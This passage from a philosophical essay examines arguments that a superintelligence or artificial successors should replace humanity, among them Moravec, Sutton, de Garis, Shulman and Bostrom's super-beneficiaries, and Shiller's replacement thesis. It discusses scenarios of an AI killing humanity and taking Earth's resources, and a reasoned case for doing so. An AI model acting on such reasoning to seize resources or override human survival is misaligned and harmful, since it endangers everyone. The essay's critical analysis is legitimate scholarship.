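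The analogy is incomplete because the new people in Bostrom's example are no better off than the old ones, so the killing achieves nothing, whereas the reference case promises an enormous gain. His verdict would apply to both cases if killing people against their will is wrong whatever the gain, but he doesn't say that it is. His strongest prohibition may not cover the reference case either. He says we must avoid existential risks at any cost, and defines them as outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A superintelligence built on Earth is Earth-originating intelligent life, so if it killed everyone and then flourished, the definition might not count that as a catastrophe.

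He does allow that we may prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile. That preference is about who comes into existence later, and it doesn't require anyone to die. Derek Shiller's argument for artificial successors starts from a similar choice.

### Moravec and Sutton on what will happen

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called intelligent robots our "mind children" and was cheerful about them displacing us. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 interview for *Wired*, describes how Moravec expected this to happen. Robots would match human intelligence by 2040 and do all the work, while people lived on taxes from automated companies. Some companies would move their operations into space. When one of these went out of business, its unsupervised research robots would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These machines would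 compete with each other, mostly by thinking, and spread towards Earth. Moravec doubted that humanity would last long after that, but expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

When Platt called this our demise, Moravec replied that the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children makes adults extinct. But children don't usually kill their parents for their property. Moravec also said that nobody would have robots imposed on them, because people would choose each upgrade in the market, but someone who buys a robot to clean the bathroom has not consented to humanity's demise.

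Moravec is often credited with the harsher remark that people will be left behind like the second stage of a rocket. A rocket stage exists only to lift something else, so the comparison implies that human lives matter only for what they lead to. But most people have plans that don't depend on what comes after them.

Moravec seems to value variety and thought. He asked Platt whether we really want more millennia of "the same old human soap opera". In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he predicts that machines will convert "coarse physical nature" into "fine-grained purposeful thought". There and in *The Universal Robot* (1991), he says that, depending on your point of view, humanity will have produced a "worthy successor" or escaped its own limitations. The description matters morally because if the robots are us, nobody has given way to anyone. He sidesteps the question of consciousness by asking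 how we could prove that a robot isn't conscious if it claims to be and seems to be. That may be a reason to treat the robot kindly, but it is a weak reason for humans to give up the planet. In 2026 the essayist Gwern drew up questions for Moravec, including whether he still believes that displacement is "the best thing we could hope for", although those words are Platt's summary in the *Wired* article.

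Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains machines through rewards, also expects AI to succeed humanity. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote him imagining that AIs take over and kill us all. He asks whether that would be so bad, points out that we succeeded earlier forms of life ourselves, and calls it "kind of arrogant" to think that our form of life should last forever. But a person can accept that humanity will end one day and still object to being killed now.

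In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that digital intelligences or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He reasoned that no single authority acts for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things tend to gain resources and power over time. The last claim may well be true, but it doesn't show that the things that gain power ought to have it. The *New York Times* reported, and Yudkowsky and Soares recount, a conversation in which Google's co-founder Larry Page told Elon Musk that kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Page's claim has the same gap. "Best" here can only mean best at competing, and a winner in that sense, such as a swarm of locusts that eats a farmer's crop, need not deserve what it gains.

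### De Garis, the young Yudkowsky and Faggella on what should happen

Hugo de Garis, who led projects to build artificial brains in Belgium and China, has been writing about the moral dilemmas of such machines since *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). He calls a godlike machine an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. He predicts that billions will die in a war between Cosmists, who want to build artilects, and Terrans, who oppose building them for fear of extermination. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he says that losing the human species would be a smaller tragedy than never seeing an artilect born, because one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion people. He admits that this sounds monstrous in human terms.

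In *The Artilect War* (2008), de Garis estimates that a human brain processes 10¹⁶ bits per second and that an artilect the size of an asteroid would process 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times as many. This looks like a comparison of hardware. If processing speed determined worth, a computer that processed 10¹⁶ bits per second would be worth as much as one person. De Garis says that the top supercomputers of the time were close to that speed but far from intelligent by human standards. Engineers who permanently shut down one of those machines were not committing anything close to murder.

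Three of de Garis's six arguments for Cosmism appeal to human curiosity, economic momentum and military rivalry, which explain why people will build artilects but not why they should. Two others present the work as a religion for scientists, who would be building gods. The last is that our 80-year lives look puny in a universe billions of years old with a trillion trillion stars. But the scale of the universe doesn't make human lives matter less, since a toothache hurts as much in a large universe as in a small one. Even an artilect the size of an asteroid would look puny by the same comparison.

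De Garis only partly accepts the Cosmist view and calls himself both a Cosmist and a Terran. He says a true Cosmist would keep quiet and get on with the work, but he wants humanity to have the chance to stop it. When he asks audiences whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe us out, the vote usually splits about evenly. These votes are weak evidence about the reference case, because voting to run that risk is different from agreeing to die.

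The young Eliezer Yudkowsky was less hesitant. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay containing an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The Singularity was the point at which minds smarter than ours would make the future impossible for us to predict.

Two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) said he had got large parts of the essay wrong. He had assumed that these minds, which he called the Powers, would be ethical and therefore let him live. He still expected them to be ethical, but now thought they might take people apart for spare atoms because "simple efficiency may require it". He was willing to accept this outcome, which is very close to the reference case. He asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die giving birth to something greater,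 since every earlier generation had died and humanity certainly would too within a billion years. That doesn't make the killing easier to justify, because every murder victim would have died eventually.

Yudkowsky had trusted that a sufficiently smart mind would also be a good one. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) quotes his essay's definition of smartness, which covers what a mind finds obvious, can invent and can comprehend, but not what it cares about. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treats the benevolence of a transhuman mind as a separate question that depends on design. Yudkowsky later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". He argues that minds able to modify themselves precisely will tend to keep their original motivations, so a mind that begins with bad aims won't necessarily outgrow them. Similarly, the orthogonality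 thesis holds that almost any final goal can accompany any level of intelligence.

Daniel Faggella, founder of the AI research firm Emerj, campaigns for a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious, sustain itself and keep developing new powers. Faggella thinks the purpose of advanced AI is to create such a mind, which brings him closer than Moravec or Sutton to claiming a duty. He also favours slowing AI development until people have a better idea of what would make a successor worthy.

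| | What he values | Must the successor be conscious? | Forecast, preference or duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Flourishing and self-direction | Not discussed | A preference for improvement, with a ban on coercion |
| Bostrom | Posthuman goods that people would endorse | Implied, since he values well-being and experience | A duty to give people access, and none to give way |
| Moravec | Thought and new possibilities | He sidesteps the question | A forecast he welcomes |
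| Sutton | The continued development of intelligence | Not part of his argument | A forecast, with advice to welcome it |
| De Garis | Godlike intelligence | Not stated | A preference, held with misgivings |
| Yudkowsky in 1998 | Whatever ethical superhuman minds would achieve | Not stated | Close to a duty |
| Faggella | Conscious life with growing powers | Yes | Close to a duty, but not an urgent one |

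### The argument they share

Those who welcome succession rely, with variations, on an argument like this:

1. A future is better the more intelligence or complexity it contains.
2. A superintelligence would bring about more of these than humans would.
3. So humans should not stand in its way.

Intelligence is mostly valuable for what people do with it. It is no better, for example, for a poisoner to be clever than stupid. A defender of the first premise could answer that understanding is good in itself, so a world in which someone has proved a deep but useless theorem may be slightly better than one in which nobody has. That is plausible, but part of what we admire is that someone understands the proof. If an unconscious machine printed correct proofs in an otherwise empty universe, nobody would understand them. So even a defence of intelligence for its own sake may need the successor to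 be conscious, and only Faggella clearly requires that.

The second premise concerns what a superintelligence would do with the universe, but the definition of superintelligence describes only the mind's abilities, so the premise is not true by definition. Bostrom's paperclip maker would be brilliant but would leave an extremely monotonous universe. Even a mind that loved complexity might produce less variety alone than it would with humans around.

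"Standing in its way" could mean refusing to build a superintelligence or refusing to yield once one exists, and most of these writers are thinking about building. De Garis's cosmic tragedy is that no artilect is ever built. In the reference case the machine already exists, so that tragedy is no longer possible, and advocates of succession need a separate argument for why it should also take Earth. They could reply that an existing mind, unlike an unbuilt one, may have needs and claims of its own. That reply has some force, but it relies on the machine's interests rather than its intelligence.

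The conclusion also contains a "should" that appears in neither premise. De Garis may care more about artilects than about humanity, but that does not oblige other people to die for them. He lists among the Terrans' arguments the complaint that Cosmists are supremely selfish because they risk everyone's lives for their own project.

### Progress with nobody left to enjoy it

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes how evolution could continue while everything we value disappears. He imagines a society of minds that run as software and compete for work. In one scenario, they gradually hand over their mental functions to specialised modules that perform them better. Eventually the economy contains structures far more intricate and intelligent than anything today, but no being whose welfare matters morally. In another, the minds survive but humour, love and play disappear,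 because those who spend time on them lose out to those who only work. Bostrom concludes that controlling this process in the long run would require a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level.

The process resembles the one Moravec described, but he thought competition would leave a cyberspace where "almost everything that happens is meaningful". Competition favours whatever gains resources, and he gives no good reason to think this will also be meaningful to anyone. Bostrom's scenarios show only what is possible, and it might turn out that highly intelligent minds have to be conscious. But the argument that people should give up their lives because their successor is intelligent depends on this, and nobody has shown that it is true.

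Yudkowsky now argues against the position he held in 1998. Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours, and they think humanity should build a superintelligence someday. But they argue that most possible minds would not share this concern for others. Such a mind would probably take every resource within its reach and leave no room for anyone else, including any aliens who might have lived in the regions it took over. They call this a cosmic paradox of tolerance, because people who want a diverse future can't hand it to a mind that would make everything the same.

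Soares illustrates the point with a parable. An engineer says he isn't worried about the AI's values, because he values complexity and the AI's aims are bound to be complex. The AI then burns every human and the whole biosphere for fuel, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. No two puppets say the same thing, so the shows are complex in the technical sense, but they have no audience. The AI never had feelings, and it had itself dismantled long ago to make room for more shows.

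The parable is an effective counterexample to the first premise because it describes a universe that is full of complexity but worth nothing to anybody. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that a superintelligence built soon would produce something like this universe is much more contestable. The prediction also can't settle a version of the reference case in which the "good" is the happiness of conscious beings and the machine would deliver it. Their remaining objection to that version is that wiping out humanity would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right". Many people will agree, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why a large enough gain could not outweigh the tragedy.

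Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses the pair of hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind their concern about safety. They are open about it in the supplement, where they call a future locked into the values of 21st-century humans "outright dystopian". Someone who wants humans to remain in charge forever would disagree with them as well as with Moravec. But they hope for a future in which humans or their descendants live alongside alien civilisations, which does not require anyone to give up their life for those civilisations.

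An advocate of succession could object that even this broad concern for minds is a human standard, which a superintelligence need not meet. In Soares's own parable, someone points out that an AI obsessed with titanium cubes would find our endless happy civilisations monotonous. That is true, but calling succession good also applies a standard, and an AI's preference for cubes is no reason for people to die.

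Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* argues that people have always identified with the next generation, however strange its world looked, and can do so again even if this generation is made of silicon. It takes up Musk's remark that humanity may be a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer's main system, and suggests that this could answer the old question of what human life is for. Sutton likewise told Patel that we can choose to see the machines as our offspring. This attitude might help someone who had already decided to make way for the machines, but parents who are proud of their children don't owe them their lives. And since Sutton says the choice is ours, people who feel no kinship with the machines are not making a mistake by his account.

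Faggella's position is harder to answer because he can agree that an unconscious superintelligence deserves nothing and that people should wait until they know how to build something better. But if the successor's consciousness is what makes its future worth having, a less intelligent successor with equally good experiences would be just as worthy. Faggella would then have to rely on his other condition, the growth of new powers, and explain why those powers matter when they make nobody's life better.

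## Beings that gain more welfare from the same resources

Utilitarians count welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the being who lives it, so a superintelligence's powers would matter to them if those powers made lives better. If a superintelligence were conscious and got far more welfare from Earth's matter and energy than humans do, it would be a utility monster. Nozick introduced the utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as a creature that gains enormously more from every sacrifice than other people lose by making it. He thought utilitarianism would have us all "sacrificed in the monster's maw", and counted this against the theory.

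Parfit (1986) replies in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* that the example is a bad test. For one creature to deserve all of humanity's resources, its life would have to be millions of times more worth living than ours, and we can't imagine such a life "even in the dimmest way". But he thinks we can imagine a different utility monster, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. These people never suffer, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes". If there are enough of them, their total happiness exceeds that of ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit uses the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the view that such a population would be better.

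Parfit says we couldn't maximise happiness this way in practice, because each person needs a lot of resources just to reach the point where life becomes worth living. He doesn't think this rescues the theory, since a moral principle should give acceptable answers in imaginary cases too. The obstacle would also be smaller for digital minds, which might reach that point on very little energy and wouldn't have to live drab lives.

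Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, suspects that a single being's happiness has an upper limit. It would seem foolish to trade fifty more good years for a coin flip between a hundred good years and instant death, so the second fifty years are apparently worth less than the first. He suggests the reason is that people can complete their main projects in a normal lifespan. But a superintelligence might have projects that take a billion years, so its limit could be much higher than ours.

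Suffering doesn't seem to have a limit of this kind. Chappell imagines a monster that cannot die and is in constant agony. Some resources that nobody owns yet could spare a human a week of mild suffering or the monster a year of torture. Giving them all to the monster seems right, even though only one individual benefits. In a harder version, humanity is about to die out anyway and could give up its last few years to relieve the monster. Chappell admits that a duty to do this is much less obvious, but he thinks a utilitarian can defend it without embarrassment.

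His best explanation for why the two monsters seem so different is that many of us are prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The reference case doesn't specify whether the superintelligence is badly off. If it is already content, prioritarians will give its extra happiness less weight, though a large enough gain could still outweigh eight billion deaths. If it is in agony and only Earth's matter can relieve it, its claim is much stronger, but that claim rests on need as well as efficiency.

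### Nine paths to a super-beneficiary

Shulman and Bostrom replace "utility monster" with "super-beneficiary" because the older term could insult the beings it describes. They list nine ways in which digital minds might get more welfare than humans from the same resources. Some of these apply under almost any theory of welfare, while others depend on a particular theory.

| Path | What a digital mind could have | Theory of welfare it needs |
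|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Copies of itself as fast as someone supplies hardware | Almost any |
| Cost of living | No need for food, housing or medicine | Almost any |
| Subjective speed | Thousands of years of experience in one calendar year | Almost any, if experienced time is what counts |
| Hedonic skew | A larger share of its life in pleasant states | One that values pleasure |
| Hedonic range | Pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce | One that values pleasure |
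| Inexpensive preferences | Desires that are trivially easy to satisfy | Preference satisfaction |
| Preference strength | Desires far stronger than ours | Preference satisfaction, with a way to compare strength between minds |
| Objective goods and flourishing | More knowledge, achievement, friendship or virtue | One on which such things are good for us whatever we feel about them |
| Mind scale | A size that yields more welfare per unit of cost | Any on which welfare varies with the size of a mind |

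The two hedonic paths rely on an argument about evolution. Natural selection gave us pleasure and pain because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and it made most pleasures fade through boredom and satiety. It may also have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while a few seconds of eating never matter as much. An engineer who wasn't designing for reproduction could build a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst pains.

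Hedonium, the matter that Bostrom imagines arranged purely for pleasure, is the extreme case of this idea. A hedonist would think there could be no better use of Earth, but someone who thinks a good life also needs friendship and achievement might value a planet of hedonium much less, because it might contain neither.

On a preference theory, minds that use very few resources could have very high welfare. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. If every satisfied desire counted equally, running many such minds would do a lot of good for the price of the electricity. That is a better reason to doubt the theory than to create the minds. Many preference theorists exclude unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could give digital minds ordinary desires for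 love and knowledge, then satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources.

Preference strength is harder to establish. In standard decision theory, the strength of a desire has meaning only relative to the same agent's other desires. If you multiplied all of an agent's utilities by a thousand, it would make the same choices. An advocate who says that the machine wants Earth a million times more than we do therefore needs another way to compare its desires with ours, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

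The argument from mind scale is that it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient at turning resources into welfare. This favours a superintelligence only if welfare grows faster than resource use as minds get bigger, because a few giant minds would then produce the most welfare. If welfare grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds would be best, and a superintelligence would use matter even more wastefully than humans do.

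Shulman and Bostrom need only one of the nine paths to work, but they do assume that a suitably designed machine could be conscious. If welfare requires consciousness, none of the paths would give any welfare to a machine that felt nothing. If preferences alone are enough for welfare, two of the paths still could.

### Why the ratio is 120 to 1

The simplest calculation compares how much energy humans and digital minds need to live. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 10 × 12 = 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. At that ratio, the energy that supports eight billion people could support 960 billion digital minds. If each month were equally good for whoever lived it, the digital minds would have 120 times as much welfare in total. The figures are only an illustration, but the calculation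 doesn't assume that digital minds have exotic pleasures or are superior to human minds.

Running the digital minds a thousand times faster than ours would not raise the ratio to 120,000 to 1 if energy use rises in step with speed. A mind running a thousand times faster takes roughly a thousand times as much hardware, so the same energy would run it for only a thousandth as long. The total would still be 120 months of experienced life, and it would fall as speeds approach the limits of technology, because each further increase in speed takes more resources than the last.

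Speed also matters because it lets one existing being benefit from an enormous quantity of resources. Some people hold "person-affecting" views, on which we have reasons to make existing beings happy but no reason to create new happy beings. On such a view, an existing superintelligence has a claim to the energy, which it could use to think faster and so live longer by its own clock, but digital minds that nobody has created yet have no claim, however little energy they would need. So it matters whether the machine in the reference case needs Earth for itself or for minds it plans to create. Shiller's argument is about whether we have reason to create such successors.

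### Welfare payments, votes and children

People who reject utilitarianism may still think a state should support those who cannot support themselves, give every citizen a vote and let people have children. Shulman and Bostrom argue that these ordinary principles would put humans in serious difficulty if digital minds had the same moral status as people.

Suppose a government taxes automated industry and pays everyone an equal basic income, and the fund is just large enough to keep every human alive. If a hundred digital minds are then added for each human, everyone's payment drops to 1/101 of what a human needs. A digital mind that costs 1/120 as much to sustain can live on this, but the humans starve. Treating all recipients equally is enough to produce this result, even if officials don't try to maximise total welfare. Rationing by benefit would be no better for humans, because officials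 would give a digital mind another year of life before giving a human another day.

The digital minds would also have a hundred votes for every human vote, so they could change tax and property law. A libertarian could reply that a majority has no more right to take someone's land than a thief does. But most people accept that elected governments may tax landowners, so to agree with the libertarian they would need to explain why a government elected mostly by digital minds may not.

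The obvious remedy is to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept the same restriction on humans in a similar position. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably ration births or make parents set aside enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, the law might make them share their vote with the copies. These rules seem fair, and they don't favour humans over machines.

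Such rules work only if governments adopt them early. Once billions of digital minds exist, they have real needs and aren't to blame for having been created. But equality protects humans too. A starving newcomer may have a claim to part of your food, but the same principle gives you a claim to part of it as well. That principle might justify painful rationing, but it wouldn't justify giving digital minds the whole planet.

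### The cost of delay

The welfare argument becomes more extreme when it includes people who could live in the future. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates what it costs to delay colonising space. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ stars. He assumes that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. The number of simulated people who could be alive at once is therefore

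10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each lived for a century, every century of delay would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives, and every second about 10²⁹ fewer. Even without counting simulated lives, Bostrom estimates that a second's delay would mean more than 10¹³ fewer lives, assuming ten billion biological humans around each star.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who wants the largest total of welfare should put safety well ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of never colonising space by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

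But this reasoning no longer protects people once a superintelligence exists and can colonise space safely, because the risk has gone and only the loss from delay remains. On Bostrom's higher figure, a delay of 8 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds would prevent as many future lives as there are people alive now. On his lower figure, a delay of less than a thousandth of a second would do the same. If taking Earth apart to build spacecraft let the machine start expanding one second earlier, a total utilitarian would have to approve, even though there would be no time to ask for anyone's consent. This would be true even of a machine that did exactly what its utilitarian designers intended.

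Other planets might supply the matter almost as quickly, but on these numbers even a tiny saving of time is enough.

On a person-affecting view, the delay itself harms nobody, because people who never come into existence don't miss anything. Sudden extinction, by Bostrom's estimate, would take an average of about forty years from each person alive. People with this view may still want fast progress for the sake of those already alive. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, note that a superintelligence might soon free people from biological ageing, which gives those who care about their own or their families' survival a reason not to wait too long. Because that reason depends on those people surviving, it can't justify killing them to save time.

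The sacrifices would not end with humanity, either. Baum and Owe (2022) point out in *Earth-Cosmos Binary* that an AI spreading through space might discover better ways to use matter, and would then have to decide whether to rebuild what it had already made. The minds that replaced us could then be replaced themselves. Since the accessible universe is finite, the replacements would presumably stop at some point, and the last generation would survive to benefit. Until then, each generation would be in danger as soon as someone invented a more efficient one.

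### How much would a small share be worth to humans?

Instead of surrendering everything, humans could keep some resources. Baum and Owe would preserve Earth and its surroundings for existing life and let people or machines optimise the rest of the cosmos. Bostrom proposes a similar but much larger preserve, the Milky Way. Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01% share could also be generous. Earth intercepts about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so 0.01% of the Sun's light would be more than 200,000 times what reaches us now.

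Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a 0.01% share would give humans more than 90% of the benefit of having everything. That depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. Economists often assume that benefit is logarithmic, so that each tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount. If today's wealth counts as zero points and each tenfold increase adds one, then humans who keep everything after total wealth grows 10¹⁰-fold get 10 points. Humans with 0.01% would be a million times richer than today but get 6 points, or 60% as much.

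| Growth in total wealth | Points if humans keep everything | Points from 0.01% | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 10¹⁰ | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 10²⁸ | 28 | 24 | 86% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 40 | 36 | 90% |

The third row corresponds to growth in proportion to the population in *Astronomical Waste*, which is 10³⁸, or about 10²⁸ times the number of people alive today. Even a whole supercluster falls slightly short of 90%. With less than ten-thousandfold growth, people would be poorer than they are now.

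The claim is much more plausible if people become satisfied at lower levels of wealth. Suppose benefit approaches a ceiling, so that someone *w* times as rich as today gets 1 − 1/*w* of the maximum. After 10¹⁰-fold growth, the small share would then provide about 99.9999% of the benefit of keeping everything. Bostrom gives some support for this assumption, observing that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means.

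He also warns that future technology may change this by letting people spend wealth on greater mental powers and much longer lives. If benefit then rose in direct proportion to wealth, 0.01% of the resources would bring humans only about 0.01% of the benefit. People enhanced in this way would be super-beneficiaries themselves and would find the compromise much less attractive.

The 90% figure has a better defence. The calculation sets zero at today's standard of living, but in the reference case people who get nothing die. If death is zero and being alive at today's standard is worth 30 points, the small share gives people 36 of a possible 40 points, or 90%. If you were already a million times richer than the average person today, would you accept a one-in-ten chance of death to become ten thousand times richer still? If not, the small share is worth more than 90% of everything to you. I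 suspect most people would refuse, so Shulman and Bostrom's claim is probably reasonable when the alternative is extinction.

### Häggström's objection and the replies

Haggstrom objected that the Milky Way preserve, though a small fraction of the whole, would still be an immense loss. If the hedonistic theory is true, he says, choosing the preserve would be far worse than any other immoral act on our planet. The same reasoning applies to the 0.01% share. If the supercluster could support 10³⁸ simulated people, 0.01% of it could support 10³⁴, or more than 10²⁴ for each person alive today.

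This objection succeeds against a total utilitarian, who values a galaxy full of pleasure just as much when there are a hundred billion others. An outcome can be 99.99% as good as another and still be worse by 10³⁴ lives, and someone who must do the most good has to care about those lives. Haggstrom's comparison with murder is less convincing, because people who keep the Milky Way don't kill anyone who exists. They only fail to create beings who would have been happy. The only ones who might die in this example are the humans, if they are denied the preserve that would have saved them.

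A utilitarian who wants all the resources still has reason to compromise if fighting for them risks losing everything. Suppose the advocates of hedonium can either accept 99.99% of the resources or fight for all of them and get nothing if they lose. They should fight only if they are more than 99.99% sure of winning. Humans who would gain 90% of what they want from the remaining 0.01% should likewise accept it unless their chance of winning everything is above 90%. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that competitors with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* concludes that the most likely route to a future close to the best possible is partial moral agreement combined with trade or compromise.

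These bargains work because humans want a small region very much and utilitarians want a large one. They are harder to reach if both sides always want more. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that in some of these cases, everyone could contribute to something they all value. In its example, each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a shared good. By pooling their resources, they get a million times as much of the shared good as each could get alone, so each is a thousand times better off by their own standards. But this requires a great many parties. If humanity and one superintelligence contributed equally, pooling would only double what each could get alone. The shared good also might not include human survival.

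Bargaining gives the stronger side no reason to share if it is certain to win. A utilitarian who could safely hand over all of Earth's resources would have no bargaining reason to keep any. But in the reference case the machine asks people not to resist, which would be odd if resistance made no difference to it. If the machine would lose more by overcoming humanity than by leaving it a small share, it should leave the share even by utilitarian standards.

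Moral uncertainty is a reason to compromise that doesn't depend on anyone's power. Suppose you are nearly sure that total utilitarianism is true but think there is some chance that humans have a right to survive. If you score the options under each theory from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), total surrender scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under the rights theory. The small share scores 0.9999 under utilitarianism and 0.6 under the rights theory, using the less favourable logarithmic figure. The small share is therefore better if you give the rights theory a probability of more than about one in 6,000.

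Haggstrom's objection applies again here, because a utilitarian can reject a scoring that counts the loss of 10³⁴ lives and the loss of eight billion equally, as the worst that can happen on each theory. If you compare the losses directly, the utilitarian theory will dominate even when you think it is probably false. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling uncertainty have this result, though they find it more plausible to set something aside for existing people. I think they are right, since otherwise any theory could determine our decisions just because more would be at stake if it were true. But a convinced utilitarian doesn't have to share this judgement about how to act under uncertainty.

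Baum and Owe add that a preserve would be insurance against a practical mistake. An AI that tried to fill the cosmos with happiness might fill it with smiley faces instead, and a protected Earth would still have some value. This is a good reason for caution in real life, but it doesn't apply in the reference case, where the machine's claim is true. They also suggest that preserving Earth might be valuable enough in itself to make the division the best outcome rather than a compromise, but they say they cannot definitively reject the argument for optimising everything.

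Even a fair bargain might not last. Once humans had lost most of their power, a utilitarian majority of digital minds would have the same reason to take the remaining 0.01% of resources as it had to want the first 99.99%. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement. They worry that engineering consent in this way may be wrong, but reply that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences. The promise itself is also a simpler moral reason to leave the humans alone. But a strict utilitarian would keep it only while breaking it did less good, so people would be unwise to give up the 99.99% because of that promise.

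## The argument for replacing humanity with artificial successors

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) is about the choice of whom to create, which arises before the problem of sharing resources with existing digital minds. Shiller asks whether people should keep having human children if they could instead create artificial creatures with better lives. He concludes that our species should come to an end and leave its resources to those creatures.

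### The premises

The argument depends on five claims:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and whatever free will we have.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human failings.
3. Where people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations will be. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
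4. Land, energy and raw materials would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures.
5. Humanity could die out without great cost to the people alive at the time.

He uses these to argue for the Artificial Replacement Thesis, which is that once people can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race".

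The creatures Shiller has in mind are less exotic than super-beneficiaries. They would need lasting health, wisdom, emotional stability and concern for each other, but not superhuman pleasures. Natural selection didn't favour happiness for its own sake, so we age, want things we can't have, give in to temptation and treat each other cruelly. Shiller sees no reason why a designer would have to copy these flaws.

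It may be too optimistic to expect artificial successors to be free of cruelty. A designer can rule out arthritis by building a machine without joints, but ruling out cruelty requires making the machine care about others. As Yudkowsky came to accept, intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will.

The claim about resources is separate from the claim about better lives. Humans have turned a large share of Earth's surface into farmland to feed themselves, and creatures that needed no food could make the same resources go much further. Shiller thinks a stronger thesis is about equally plausible: because wild animals suffer so much, people should also eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures.

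### From sparing future people to helping them

Suppose a country can conserve its oil or burn it all within a generation. The decision will affect where people live, whom they meet and when they conceive, so after a couple of centuries nobody alive will be someone who would have existed under the other policy. Suppose it burns the oil, and its later inhabitants are poor but still have lives worth living. None of them can say that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Most of us still think the policy was wrong. Philosophers use the name "non-identity problem" for the difficulty of explaining why.

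Shiller turns the common verdict about cases like this one into a Future Nonmaleficence Principle, without trying to solve the problem itself. The principle forbids us to improve our own lives when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice changes who they are. He then argues that anyone who accepts this principle will find it hard to reject the Future Beneficence Principle.

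A critic might say that burning the oil *makes* future lives worse, while refusing to make a sacrifice only *allows* them to be worse than they could have been. Shiller distrusts this distinction because he thinks much of its appeal comes from a different one, between intending a result and merely foreseeing it, and neither of his principles refers to intentions.

The critic could say instead that we may not lower people's well-being but don't have to raise it. The non-identity problem helps Shiller here, because our choice determines who will exist and so doesn't lower or raise the well-being of any particular future person. A ban on lowering well-being can then only forbid choosing a future with less of it over one with more, which is the same as requiring us to choose the better future.

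It might help to pick a baseline, such as the future that would come if everyone carried on as usual, and say that we may not make the world worse than that but needn't make it better. Shiller doubts that such a baseline exists when the whole shape of the future depends on what we do. Having human children does look like a fairly clear default, but a default can be bad. For example, if everyone is already burning oil, this baseline would permit them to continue.

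Shiller adds that most large policies do both good and harm in the far future. If only the harm counted, we would have to reject many policies that are good on the whole, so the benefits must have some weight too. This argument is weaker, because a benefit can make up for a harm without giving anyone a reason to produce it. Many parents think the joys in a child's life make up for its pains, but don't think they would have neglected anything by staying childless. A critic can treat a policy's benefits the same way. This answers the point about mixed policies but not the point about identity. A critic who wants to condemn burning the oil still has to explain what was wrong with it if it left nobody worse off.

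### What the thesis does not ask of anyone

The proposal is less violent than the word "engineer" suggests. Shiller rules out imposing extinction on people who don't want it, and nobody would have to commit suicide. The last humans would grow old and die as people do now, in the company of each other and their artificial descendants. Shiller calls replacement "the good and decent thing" to do, but he allows that people may have a right to have human children, and that a species that declined to replace itself might do nothing wrong.

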